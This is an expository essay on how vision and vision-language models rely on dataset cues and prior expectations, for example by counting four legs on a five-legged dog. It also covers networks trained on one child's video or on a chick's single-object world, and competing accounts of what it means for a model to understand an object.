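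This text-only model can't have used the X-rays, so it must have relied on patterns in the questions and options. Training on 100,000 practice questions gave it an advantage over the radiologists, who hadn't studied how the benchmark's questions were written. It learned the dataset signature of a set of questions, much as Liu and He's networks learned those of image collections. Its success is strong evidence against using the benchmark to measure who reads X-rays best, but we can infer little from it about how the other models reached their answers.

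### Subtracting lucky guesses

The mirage score exaggerates how much a model can work out from the text, because it counts lucky guesses as retained ability. Suppose a model scores 60% with images and 45% without them on questions with four options. Its mirage score is 45/60, or 75%. But a model that knew nothing would still score 25%. If *k* is the share of questions a model can answer and it guesses the rest at random, its accuracy is

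*A* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*

where *c* is the chance of a lucky guess. Solving for *k* gives (*A* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), so the corrected ratio is

(*A*_without − *c*)/(*A*_with − *c*) = (45 − 25)/(60 − 25) = 57%

The correction is larger for yes-or-no questions, which make up one of the six benchmarks. Random guessing would get half of them right, so a model that scored 70% with images and guessed at random without images would have a mirage score of 71%.

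Asadi and colleagues published enough figures to correct the ratio for three models on three benchmarks. MMMU-Pro covers academic subjects and has four options per question, while MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MicroVQA (microscopy) have five:

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
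| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

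The correction lowers the average from 63% to 47%. That is still high for a test of vision, but the images now account for slightly more than half of what the models achieve beyond guessing. The scores also contradict the paper's claim that every model scored more without images than it gained from them. On MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points from them. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points from them.

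### Did the models use the images they had?

Even a corrected ratio can't show whether a model uses the image when it has one. Suppose a question mentions a patient's fever and cough, and the X-ray shows pneumonia. A model could reach the right diagnosis from either the text or the X-ray. If it gives the same diagnosis without the X-ray, the text was enough, but the model may still have used the X-ray when it had it.

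*Mirage Probes* (2026) acknowledges that an answer alone doesn't show whether the model ignored an image it was given. It labels answers by comparing a model's responses with and without the image, then tests whether a probe can recover the labels from the model's representations. The pneumonia example applies here too: the labels may be wrong because similar responses can come from different evidence. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images.

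Some of their results suggest that models do look at the object. They removed every question that any of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without images, which left 428 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro. With the images, the three models answered 67% to 73% of these correctly. Models that ignored the images would mostly have repeated their wrong answers, and random guessing would have got about 25% right.

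The evidence is weaker for specialised images. On the 240 remaining microscopy questions, the models scored 15% to 23% with the images, about the same as random guessing. These may have been the hardest questions, since images raised accuracy on the full microscopy benchmark by 18 to 37 points. Accuracy on the remaining medical questions was in between, at 39% to 52%.

### Five-legged dogs

When the text and the image lead to the same answer, a model's score can't show which one it relied on. Testing the model on a picture that contradicts what the text suggests can show this, just as a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin can show whether a model relies on shape or texture.

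Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made altered pictures of familiar things for *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They had an image generator draw animals and then add one leg to each. After human checking, they kept 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They also changed one element in logos, flags, chess positions and game boards, for example by giving the Adidas logo a fourth stripe. The test set also included optical illusions and patterned grids.

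People had to check the pictures because image generators tend to draw things as they usually look. When asked for an Audi with five rings, one generator often drew four. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), only 110 of 302 generated counting pictures were usable, partly because of ambiguity and poor image quality.

Vo and colleagues tested five leading models of mid-2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. All five answered every question about 66 ordinary pictures correctly. On the altered set, their accuracy averaged 17.05% overall and 2.12% on the animals. Of their answers on this set, 75.70% matched the expected but false one, such as four legs for a five-legged dog. The score for optical illusions includes unaltered versions, and counting only the altered illusions would lower the overall average to about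 13%.

Some of these pictures are hard to count from, regardless of what the model learned in training. The models never counted the lines of an altered Go board correctly, and a model that can't count that many lines may give the usual number instead. They were also much less accurate on car badges than on shoe logos (0.44% against 17.57%), perhaps because badges take up less of the picture. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

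Difficulty with counting can't be the whole explanation, though. When the researchers asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether an animal had four legs, the models were always right on ordinary pictures but right only 25.11% of the time on altered ones, where random guessing would score about 50%.

Vo and colleagues invented the pattern in the grids, so no model could have known it from the web, and then changed one cell. The models counted the contents of that cell correctly only 22.44% of the time, and 43.45% of their answers matched the number that the surrounding cells would suggest. A model has to use the picture to make that mistake. It had picked up the overall pattern but missed the detail that the question asked about.

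### What removing the background changed

In the background-swap tests, image classifiers sometimes labeled an image by the object's surroundings instead of the object. Vo and colleagues found a related effect when they removed the background from their altered pictures. Accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of expected but false answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. They concluded that the background leads the models to give the usual answer.

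Accuracy rose only about half as much as the share of expected answers fell, so many answers changed from the expected number to another wrong one. Removing the background may also make the parts easier to see, as cropping seems to have done in ObjectNet. For abstract pictures such as flags, the researchers sometimes changed the surroundings substantially, which could make the subject harder to recognise. The gain shows that the rest of the picture affects the answer, but it doesn't show how much of that effect comes from expectation.

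The image encoders seem to have captured the legs, since a linear probe on their representations counted them with 95.26% accuracy. Vo and colleagues therefore suspected that the language model overrides visual information. But the probe may have relied partly on traces of editing, because the generator had edited only the pictures with an extra leg. And as the Waterbirds experiments showed, information that a probe can read may have little influence on the answer.

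### CounterCount

A better test would use only small numbers, so that counting itself is easy. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is such a test, with 554 pairs of pictures. The two pictures in a pair show the same subject with the same background and lighting, but differ in the number of one part. For example, a parrot may have two legs in one picture and four in the other, or a cottage one chimney and three. Most questions came with four possible answers, including both the true number and the usual one.

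They tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, and GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July:

| | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%. The usual number therefore accounts for 77% of their errors, compared with about a third if they had picked wrong options at random. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, but on altered ones it did worse than Gemma-4-31B, a model anyone can download, which scored 64.6%.

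The comparison with people is a little unfair to the models. Each human answer is the majority vote of 25 people, which hides individual mistakes. These people also had to pass a qualifying trial in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew to expect strange animals. But warning the models that some images might be altered raised their average only to 53.8%, so the lack of a warning explains little of the gap.

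These results also show that models do use images. A model that answered only from expectation would score close to 0% on the altered pictures. The models chose the two other wrong options in 11.4% of answers, or about 6% each. If they picked the right option by luck equally often, they still got the number from the picture in about 44% of cases.

How often the models gave an object's usual number of parts depended on what was altered. They did so 64% to 67% of the time when a part was missing, as with a three-legged cat, compared with 22% to 36% when parts had been added. They were right for 20% of altered insects and other crawling creatures but for 82% of altered houses. A missing leg is easy to overlook, and the number of chimneys on a house varies more than the number of legs on an insect.

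This helps explain why the models did so much better on CounterCount than on the 2025 test. The 2025 test added only one leg to each animal, while CounterCount has a giraffe with five heads. CounterCount also offered a choice of answers and tested newer models, so the difference between the two averages doesn't measure how much models improved in a year.

### Why a model falls back on the usual number

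To find out what triggers the usual answer, Alzahrani and colleagues first replaced the animal's name in the question, so that "this parrot" became "this animal". This made almost no difference, which suggests that recognising the parrot in the picture is enough to produce the expected number. A name can still strengthen the effect, since Vo and colleagues had found that writing a subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by a further two to six points.

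Next, they blurred everything except the parts to be counted, to make the subject harder to recognise. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points. That is far less than Vo and colleagues gained by removing backgrounds, but the visible parts often still revealed the subject, because parts such as a bird's legs are recognisable on their own.

They also examined *attention*, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the calculation. Two models gave the counted parts 35.2% and 19.6% more attention when they answered correctly than when they answered wrongly. This may only mean that conspicuous parts attract more attention and are easier to count, so the researchers also changed the attention directly. They marked the relevant region by hand and, in a small share of the model's attention units, doubled or tripled that region's weight relative to the rest of the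 picture. In some versions, they also hid everything else from those units.

This change raised accuracy in all 14 models they could modify, by 3.3 points on average. Since it added no information to the picture, Alzahrani and colleagues concluded that the models had the evidence but underused it. The gain gives that conclusion only limited support, because they tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best, which makes an increase more likely even if the method does little. Average accuracy on altered pictures also remained about 40 points below that on ordinary ones.

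Letting models reason before they answer also helped only a little. CounterCount tested this on four of its 16 models and found that accuracy rose by 3.8 points, compared with 4.3 points across all 16 from the warning about altered images. In the 2025 experiments, as reasoning got longer, accuracy on a subset of questions rose to about 40%, then fell. When o4-mini could also crop and enlarge the picture, its accuracy rose only from 23.18% to 25.08%, because it used those tools for fewer than a third of the questions.

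The evidence on whether examples help is mixed. Vo and colleagues found that showing models other altered pictures with the right answers didn't help, but *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* reached a more favourable conclusion.

### Later scores and other tasks

Some newer models do much better on Vo and colleagues' test than the five models tested in 2025, the best of which scored 20.25. The developer ByteDance Seed published an undated comparison in which GPT-5.4 scored 42.8, Gemini 3 Flash 66.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.5, and its own Seed2.0 Lite 80.6. ByteDance has an interest in the result, and its settings may have differed from the original test's. The test has been public since 2025, so some developers may have trained their models on similar pictures. Even so, the higher scores make it hard to argue that models trained this way must always answer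 from expectation rather than from the image.

General ability doesn't predict these scores well. In the same comparison, GPT-5.4 had the highest score on MathVision, a test of mathematics with pictures, and the lowest on the altered pictures. The spread suggests that how developers train a model matters, as well as its size or the amount of data. Vo and colleagues found that models specifically trained to count averaged 36.02%, about twice the score of the leading general models of 2025. They also found that larger versions tended to do worse in two families of models, though in CounterCount larger versions usually did better.

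Expectations also affect tasks that don't involve counting. In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used AIMv2, a model that matches images with text, to search a collection of faces for "good". Smiling faces were more common among the top results than in the whole collection.

How strongly a model's expectations interfere with its reading of an image varies by task. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested GPT-5 (2025) on altered pictures from five areas. When counting, it was right 15.1% of the time and gave the expected but false answer 84.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 31.5% on medical pictures, 44.3% on fashion, 57.7% on whether an object was present, and 85.1% on industrial pictures. It scored lower on the unaltered industrial pictures (72.6%), so part of its success on the altered ones may come from a tendency to report something unusual. It got only 60.8% right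 on the unaltered medical pictures, which suggests that it had trouble reading the pictures as well as setting aside its expectations.

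## Learning objects from one narrow source

The models in the counting tests had learned from a large part of the web but still often counted four legs on a five-legged dog. So a broad training set doesn't ensure that a model relies on what the image shows, and it may not be necessary for learning to recognise objects either. Children learn what a ball is mostly from one home and a few people, and a newly hatched chick can learn to recognise an object even if it has seen no other. Researchers have trained networks on close copies of such narrow experience to find out how much they can learn from it.

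### Words from one child's video

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues trained a network on video from a camera that one child wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video covered about 1% of his waking time and supplied 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The network works much like CLIP, with one half for images and one for text. Training makes the representations of a frame and an utterance similar if the two occurred together and dissimilar if they did not. Nobody labelled any objects, and the image half had trained beforehand only on the child's own video.

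In the test, the network received a word and four pictures and had to choose the matching picture, so guessing scores 25%. Some pictures were frames from the child's videos, and others showed single objects on a white background:

| Model | Frames from the child's video (22 words) | Objects on white (64 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's video | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, with the utterances shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
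| Same, with random settings in the image half | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Image half from the child's video, last step trained on labelled pictures of the kind tested | 81.6% | 90.7% |

On the child's own frames, the network came within about five points of CLIP, which had trained on over 600 times as many images. But these held-out test frames came from the same videos as the training frames, and some categories, such as "floor" and "hand", are ambiguous enough to lower CLIP's score too. The white-background pictures are closer to a cross-dataset test. After the same correction for guessing as the mirage scores, the child's network scored about 49% on familiar frames and 13% on white backgrounds, while CLIP scored 56% and 99%.

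For the last row, Vong and colleagues kept the child-trained image half fixed and trained only a new last step on labelled pictures of objects on white. The model then chose correctly 90.7% of the time, so its representation could already separate most of the objects, even on a background that the child rarely saw. This suggests that the failure was mainly in the link between word and picture, which carried over much less well. The model had little chance to learn that link for some words, since the training set contained 481 examples of "ball" but only three each of "kayak" and "pizza".

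The network also learned a shortcut from this one household. People mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand, so the network associated the word with sand.

### The same home and other homes

Results from one child may depend on peculiarities of that child's home. In *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, Vong and Lake (2026) used speech-recognition software to transcribe about 500 hours of video from three children, S (the child from the 2024 study), A and Y.

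They first trained a network only on videos of S that supplied no test frames. It scored 57.1% on the 22 words, and a network trained on the videos the test frames came from scored 56.9%. Memorizing particular scenes therefore can't explain the result, although the same rooms and toys recur across videos. Training on all of S's videos, about 3.5 times as much data as in 2024, raised the score only to 63.2%.

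Then they trained separate networks on each child's videos and tested them on a new set of words:

| Child who wore the camera | Frames from the same child (41 words) | Objects on white (60 words) |
|---|---|---|
| S | 51% | 36–37% |
| Y | 49% | 28% |
| A | 43% | 30% |

All three networks also scored above chance on frames from the other two children, but lower than on frames from their own child. The 51% figure may be slightly high because some of the test frames for S came from videos used in training. More video from S's home barely improved scores for objects on a white background. The 2024 network had scored 34.7% on those, with a slightly different set of words.

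Vong and Lake attribute the differences between children to how often people talked about what the camera showed. A's parents, for example, often discussed other things. S's videos had 9,320 pairs of frames and utterances that matched well by CLIP's measure, Y's had 3,514 and A's had 3,223. The scores on familiar frames follow the same order, but the gaps between scores aren't proportional to the gaps in matched pairs. S had nearly three times as many pairs as Y and scored two points higher, while Y had only 9% more than A and scored six points higher. Each child's test used different frames, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the score gaps.

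### Vision without words

In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) trained networks on frames from the same three children, without speech or labels. The most successful method trained the network to match altered copies of a frame, such as different crops.

To compare training sets, they tested one type of network on nine tasks, including naming objects, naming places and outlining objects. They expressed each score as a percentage of the score of the same network trained on all of ImageNet:

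| Training data | Average relative score |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet, about 1.28 million photographs | 100% |
| 200 hours of short YouTube clips | 74.5% |
| 194 hours from child S | 69.7% |
| A random tenth of ImageNet | 69.7% |
| 200 hours from cameras worn by adults | 65.6% |
| No training | 18.6% |

The networks trained on A and Y scored 66.5% and 64.5%, which shows that one child's surroundings can teach a network a great deal that is useful elsewhere. The scores don't show that the network could name objects from elsewhere by itself, because for eight of the nine tasks the researchers added a last step to link its representations to names and trained that step on labelled pictures from the task. For ImageNet, they used the full training set of 1.28 million photographs.

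The child-trained networks were also more sensitive to backgrounds. One of the nine tasks uses 50 household objects filmed against the same 11 backgrounds. The last step is trained on six of the backgrounds and tested on the other five, so recognising the background doesn't help. The child-trained networks did worse than the ImageNet network on this task, and their attention spread further beyond the object. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had the same weakness, so Orhan and Lake suggest that a network needs training on objects against many different backgrounds to learn to separate object from background.

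The training method may contribute to the dependence on the background. Two crops from a frame of a cup in a kitchen often both show the kitchen as well as the cup, so a network can make their representations similar by encoding either. If the cup appears in many rooms, the kitchen is less useful for describing cups in general. But the network trained on all of ImageNet with the same method depended less on the background, so the method can't be the whole explanation.

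Fine detail was also missing in a different experiment. The researchers trained a network on S's video to generate images, gave it the top halves of new pictures, and had it fill in the rest. It usually got the colour, texture and rough outline right but was poor at drawing a dog's legs.

### Chicks that had seen one object

Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University studies learning from far fewer objects than the hundreds in a child's home. It uses *controlled rearing*, in which researchers raise an animal from birth and control everything it sees. Chicks suit this method because they can walk on their first day and don't need a parent. They also *imprint*, meaning they become attached to a conspicuous object they see early in life and prefer to stay near it.

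*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the main experiment. Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and put each in a white chamber with a screen at either end. For the first week, the only object in the chamber was a virtual one on a screen, turning back and forth through 60° every six seconds. In the second week, one screen showed this object and the other showed an unfamiliar one. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near the familiar object.

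The test used 12 ranges of views, 11 of them new. The chicks recognised their object in all 12, even when a new view of it differed more, pixel by pixel, from the training view than the unfamiliar object did. Similarity between images alone therefore cannot explain their choices. In *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, Wood and Wood (2015) found that chicks with even less experience, only three images of an object taken 15° apart, could recognise it from new viewpoints.

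*The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks raised with one virtual object recognised objects with solid surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. Chicks also often failed to recognise an object from new viewpoints if it had moved too fast or too jerkily during the first week.

These experiments are good evidence about the effect of viewpoint but weak evidence about the effect of background. The walls were white in both weeks and both objects appeared on the same plain screens, so the background could neither help nor mislead the chicks.

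### What evolution may have supplied

Evolution shaped the chick's brain before the chick saw anything, so the single object may have taught it only a little. Wood originally concluded that newborn brains already have the machinery to recognise objects from any side. To test whether learning could be enough, Pandey and colleagues built copies of the chambers in a video game engine. They moved a virtual camera around in them, at first collecting 10,000 images for each rearing condition, and trained networks on these images alone, using five methods that need no labels.

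The networks told the two objects apart with 68.5% to 82.6% accuracy, where guessing scores 50%. But they had help that the chicks never had, because the researchers trained a last step on labelled images of both objects from 11 of the 12 ranges of views, then tested it on the remaining one. When they trained the last step on a single range, scores fell but stayed above chance. They also ran a version without labels, in which a network had to reproduce the images it was given. Four of the five networks tested this way reproduced the familiar object more accurately than the unfamiliar one.

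Part of the networks' accuracy came from their design, because convolutional networks are suited to pictures even before training. With random settings and only the last step trained, a 10-layer network scored 60.1% and a 34-layer one 76.1%. The best training method raised the 10-layer network to 88.9% but improved the 34-layer one by only 4.2 points. Someone who saw only the trained 34-layer network could easily think its ability came from the chamber, when it came mostly from the architecture.

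A four-layer network is better evidence for learning, because it scored 52.5% before training, almost exactly chance, and 77.2% afterwards. Training used no artificially altered images. It made the network's representations of frames within about 300 milliseconds of each other more similar, and those of frames further apart in time less similar. The object stays the same over such a short time while the camera's view of it shifts, so the network learns to ignore small changes of view. Chicks may need slow, smooth movement for the same reason.

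Pandey and colleagues, who include Wood, now argue that the chicks needed only a general ability to learn from views that follow one another in time. The simulations make this plausible but don't show that chicks learn this way. Evolution could still have supplied the layout of the visual system and the tendency to imprint. Waves of spontaneous activity in the eye before hatching may also have trained the brain, and the simulated networks had no equivalent. The chicks could choose where to walk and what to look at, while the networks learned from whatever the virtual camera recorded.

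### Seeing each car from more sides

In all these cases, the object's appearance varied within the narrow source as the object turned or the camera moved. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) controlled this variation directly in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*. One of their datasets has 15,000 computer-generated street scenes showing five car models from five ranges of angles, for a total of 25 combinations. Each network had to identify both the car model and the range of angles.

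The researchers excluded some combinations of car model and viewing angle from training, chosen so that each model and each angle appeared in exactly one excluded combination. For example, the training images might include no side views of a Ford Thunderbird, but still include side views of other cars and other views of the Thunderbird. The researchers then varied how many of the remaining combinations they used in training. They kept the total number of images the same, so using more combinations meant fewer images of each.

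As the number of combinations in the training set rose, the networks became much better at the ones left out. They also became somewhat worse at new images of the combinations they had seen, so networks trained on fewer combinations would have scored higher on an ordinary held-out test. The same pattern appeared with photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable and with handwritten digits in different positions and sizes. The researchers checked that the gain did not come just from training on angles closer to the missing ones.

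Training on more combinations of car and angle could help because it makes the angle a less reliable clue to the car. If each car appears equally often from *k* angles, and each angle is shared by *k* cars, guessing the car from the angle alone is right 1/*k* of the time. That is 100% with one angle per car, but only 25% with four. Even then, a network that has learned which cars go with which angles would rule out the right answer on a missing combination, because it never saw that car from that angle in training. Success on those images therefore suggests that the network has learned to treat the car and the angle separately.

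Madan and colleagues looked for this separation in individual units of the network. Suppose a unit responds most to one car model. Let *â* be its average response to that model over all angles and *ā* its average response to the other models, on a scale from 0 to 1. They defined

selectivity *S* = (*â* − *ā*)/(*â* + *ā*)

invariance *I* = 1 − (highest response to the preferred model − lowest response to it)

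and combined them into a score of √(*S* × *I*). Take a unit that responds at 0.9 to the Thunderbird from every angle and at 0.1 to all other cars. It has a selectivity of 0.8 and an invariance of 1, so it scores 0.89. A unit that responds at 0.9 only to a Thunderbird seen from the front, and at 0.1 to everything else, scores 0.30.

Networks with higher scores did better on the missing combinations. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show whether such units cause the success. Using two separate networks, one for the model and one for the angle, also helped considerably on missing combinations, although a shared network did slightly better on familiar ones.

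### Random textures in a simulator

A simulator lets engineers add variation to a source deliberately. In *domain randomization*, they change properties such as texture and lighting at random from one simulated image to the next. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) thought that, with enough of this variety, the real world might look to the model like one more variation. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, they trained a detector entirely on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. It located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres, even when other objects were present or partly hid them, and was accurate enough to guide a robot's grasp in a cluttered scene.

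*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives the reasoning in mathematical form. Let *x* be the properties that matter, such as an object's position, and *e* those that don't, such as its texture. The simulator combines them into an image *o*(*x*, *e*), and training minimises the average loss

*L* = E_e E_x E_{y|x,e} [ℓ(*o*(*x*, *e*), *y*)]

where *y* is the right answer, ℓ is the loss on one image, and E stands for an average. The simulator chooses *x* and *e* independently. If *y* doesn't depend on *e* either, a network that uses *e* can't lower its average loss by doing so, and training pushes it to ignore *e*.

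The collection of cows and camels breaks this rule because the type of ground depends on the animal. A simulator could fix this by placing each animal on grass and sand equally often. Similarly, repainting ImageNet images in random styles made texture unrelated to the object, so a network trained on them relied more on shape.

Independence is not enough, because if the training data only shows grass, the network gets no training on sand. The irrelevant property must also vary widely enough. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), which is mainly about teaching robots how to act, describes how engineers usually start by building a simulator close to the real system and measuring that system to improve the match. Random variations around the simulator can then cover the conditions the robot will meet.

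The engineer therefore has to know what *e* contains, because a network trained on randomised textures can still rely on a cue that nobody thought to vary. The networks that Stojnić and colleagues trained only on generated pictures, for instance, remained sensitive to compression and resizing. Which cues to vary also depends on the task, since texture is irrelevant to where a block lies but useful for telling a strawberry from a tomato.

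### Cases that don't fit

These experiments suggest that one source can be enough if the accompanying cues vary while the object stays the same. The successes and failures of the single-child networks are consistent with this. S's camera recorded familiar things from many distances and angles, and the network learned features useful for other pictures. But the word "hand" seldom came up without sand nearby, and the network got it wrong.

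The chicks saw three images 15° apart, covering only 30° of rotation, yet they recognised the object from outside that range. The variation in training evidently doesn't always have to cover the variation in the test. One explanation is that the chicks' brains were already prepared for how objects look as they turn. Pandey and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the chicks relied on small parts of the object that look much the same from many sides. In that case they would have passed the test without learning the object's whole shape.

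Models trained at a single hospital can also work well elsewhere, as the Stanford X-ray models did. But nobody measured how much the accompanying cues varied within that hospital.

There is also evidence that more variation doesn't always help much. The 200 hours of adults' video in Orhan and Lake's comparison came from about 50 people, who must have visited far more places than one child did. The network trained on that video still scored about four points lower than the one trained on S. The YouTube clips were even more varied but gave an advantage of only about five points. Both differences are smaller than the standard errors of roughly seven to eight points, and the collections differ in many ways besides variety. Orhan and Lake caution that similar averages can hide finer differences between the networks.

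In a similar comparison, Pandey and colleagues trained networks on video from adults going about their daily lives, then gave them the chick test. They describe the results as similar to those of networks trained in the empty chamber, but seven of the 11 networks did significantly better with the natural video, two did better with the chamber, and two showed no clear difference. Still, a white room with one object in it was a closer substitute for richer surroundings than most people would expect.

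## What would count as understanding an object

The chicks may have recognised their object by a few small parts. Whether they understood it depends partly on what "understanding" means. The simplest account is based only on a model's answers. Other accounts require a grasp of causes, a well-organised mind or network, or contact with the things that words stand for. The same model can therefore count as understanding an object on one account but not on another.

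### Answers that follow the object

On the simplest account, understanding is *robust competence*, the ability to keep giving the right answer as the surroundings change. People can test for this without agreeing on what happens inside the model, and they judge animals and one another in much the same way.

One objection is that a system can fail a test despite having the knowledge to pass it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics between *competence*, what a system knows, and *performance*, what it does. Babies, for example, know something about gravity but still drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands. When psychologists show them an object floating without support, they stare at it longer than at a supported one, as if surprised.

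A fairer test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned its grammar.

Firestone applies the same reasoning to image networks. Some patterns of visual noise make a network answer "crossword puzzle", which is less absurd than it seems because the network has to pick a label from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone showed people the same patterns with a few labels from that list, people chose the network's label more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* challenged this finding, though its reviewers noted that its reanalysis still showed some agreement above chance.

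In another case, an apparently basic difference between people and networks seems to have come from how researchers chose the test images. People could recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a picture, but their accuracy fell sharply when the patch became slightly smaller. The accuracy of networks declined gradually on the same patches, which the researchers had chosen by testing people. When others chose patches by testing networks, the networks' accuracy fell just as sharply.

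One difference between people and networks held up under this kind of scrutiny. Researchers trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two shapes were the same. The networks easily learned to judge whether shapes touched, but scored at or near chance on sameness. On one problem that people solved after six examples, the best network was still not reliably above chance after a million. Ducklings, pigeons and insects can solve similar problems. Firestone claims this difference only for networks of this design.

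Firestone also counts the texture experiments as a case of hidden competence, because networks trained on repainted pictures did use shape. That example is weaker, because it doesn't show that a network trained on ordinary photographs had already learned to use shape. His distinction better fits the networks that classified birds by their background, because they already encoded the birds themselves before anyone retrained the last step.

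A model may also pass a test by using a cue that nobody varied, so defenders of this account have to state which changes each claim covers, for example that a model recognises cows when the ground, lighting and angle change. Critics may still want to know why the model succeeds, since its past successes are a poor guide to how it will handle the next change.

### A model of causes

A *causal model* records which things influence which, so it can predict what would happen if someone changed one of them. Correlations alone can't do this. Cows and grass appear together in photographs because people keep cows on grass, and a cow led onto sand is still a cow. If the ground somehow determined the animal, the photographs could show the same correlation, but moving a cow onto sand would change it into a different animal.

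Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent which makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever produces its data. They measure how good the decisions are by the *regret* δ:

δ = average payoff of the best possible decisions − average payoff of the agent's decisions

If the regret is zero after every change, an observer can use the agent's decisions to work out the exact causal model. If the regret is a small δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities are at most roughly proportional to δ. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate enough causal model allows decisions with low regret.

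The proof looks for the point at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose an agent has to bet on "cow" or "camel" before seeing the animal, and wins 1 if it is right. Cows make up a fraction *p* of the animals. The agent knows that someone will leave the animal to chance with probability *q* and otherwise put a camel there. "Cow" is then right with probability *qp*, so the best bet switches to "cow" when

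*q* = 1/(2*p*)

If the agent switches at *q* = 0.625, *p* must be 0.8. The observer can then repeat the experiment after someone covers the ground with sand. If the agent still switches at 0.625, it is acting as if the ground has no influence on the animal. An agent that relied on the usual link between sand and camels would bet on "camel" every time. With enough of these experiments, an observer can recover even the relations between things that the agent never sees.

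The theorem makes strong assumptions. The agent must do well after changes to every part of its environment, including random mixtures of changes. It is told which change has happened, but this only makes its task easier, so the conclusion also holds for agents that do well without being told. The best decision must differ between some situations, and the agent's decision must not affect the other things that determine its payoff. Labelling a picture meets this last condition, but driving a car doesn't. The theorem also excludes some environments so finely balanced that a cause has no effect on the average payoff.

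A detector tested on one collection hasn't been tested under any of these changes, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Even with unlimited images from one collection, we could learn only how often pictures and labels occur together, and Richens and Everitt note that this generally can't establish which causes which. They expect that handling fewer changes requires less causal knowledge, but still some. Their analysis also doesn't easily cover changes in how people select the data, which are a major reason collections differ.

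Recognising cows on any ground also requires much less than a full causal model. A rule based only on the animal's features would work, even if it included nothing about why cows stand on grass. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem's agent would also have to cope with other changes, such as someone disguising all the camels as cows.

Another objection is that the theorem uses "learned" in a weak sense. It shows that an observer could extract a causal model from the agent's decisions, not that the agent contains one in any recognisable form. An enormous table listing the best decision after every possible change would count as having learned a causal model. Richens and Everitt accept this, since they claim only that the decisions contain the same information as a causal model. Anyone who thinks a table can't understand has to consider how the information is organised.

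### Order inside the network

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that have the same output but very different internals. Each network draws a single picture, one point at a time, by taking the point's coordinates and returning its colour.

One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which of 15 should be the parents of the next generation. The visitors had no fixed goal, and one line of descent happened to lead to a skull. Kumar and colleagues built a second network with the same architecture, gave it random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two networks drew practically identical pictures.

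The network's only inputs are points in a picture, so each unit's responses also form a picture. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network had irregular patterns, with no symmetry before the final layer. Changing one weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or make the skull wink, while changing one in the trained network only distorted the picture.

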